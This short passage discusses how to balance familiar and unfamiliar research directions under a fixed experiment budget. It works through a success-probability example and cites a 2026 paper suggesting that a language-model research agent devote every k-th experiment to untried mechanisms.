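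The right balance between familiar and unfamiliar directions depends on how many experiments it takes to judge a direction. Suppose that one unfamiliar direction in ten works and a project can run 60 experiments. If judging a direction takes 5 experiments, the project can try 12 and has a 72% chance of finding at least one that works. If it takes 15, the project can try only 4, and the chance falls to 34%.

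A project can also reserve some of its experiments for unfamiliar directions. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) suggests making every *k*-th experiment test a mechanism the agent has never tried, even if it seems unlikely to work, and developing a few different designs in parallel. The paper presents both suggestions as hypotheses, based on a single run. Testing the first with *k* = 10 would take only 10 of every 100 experiments.
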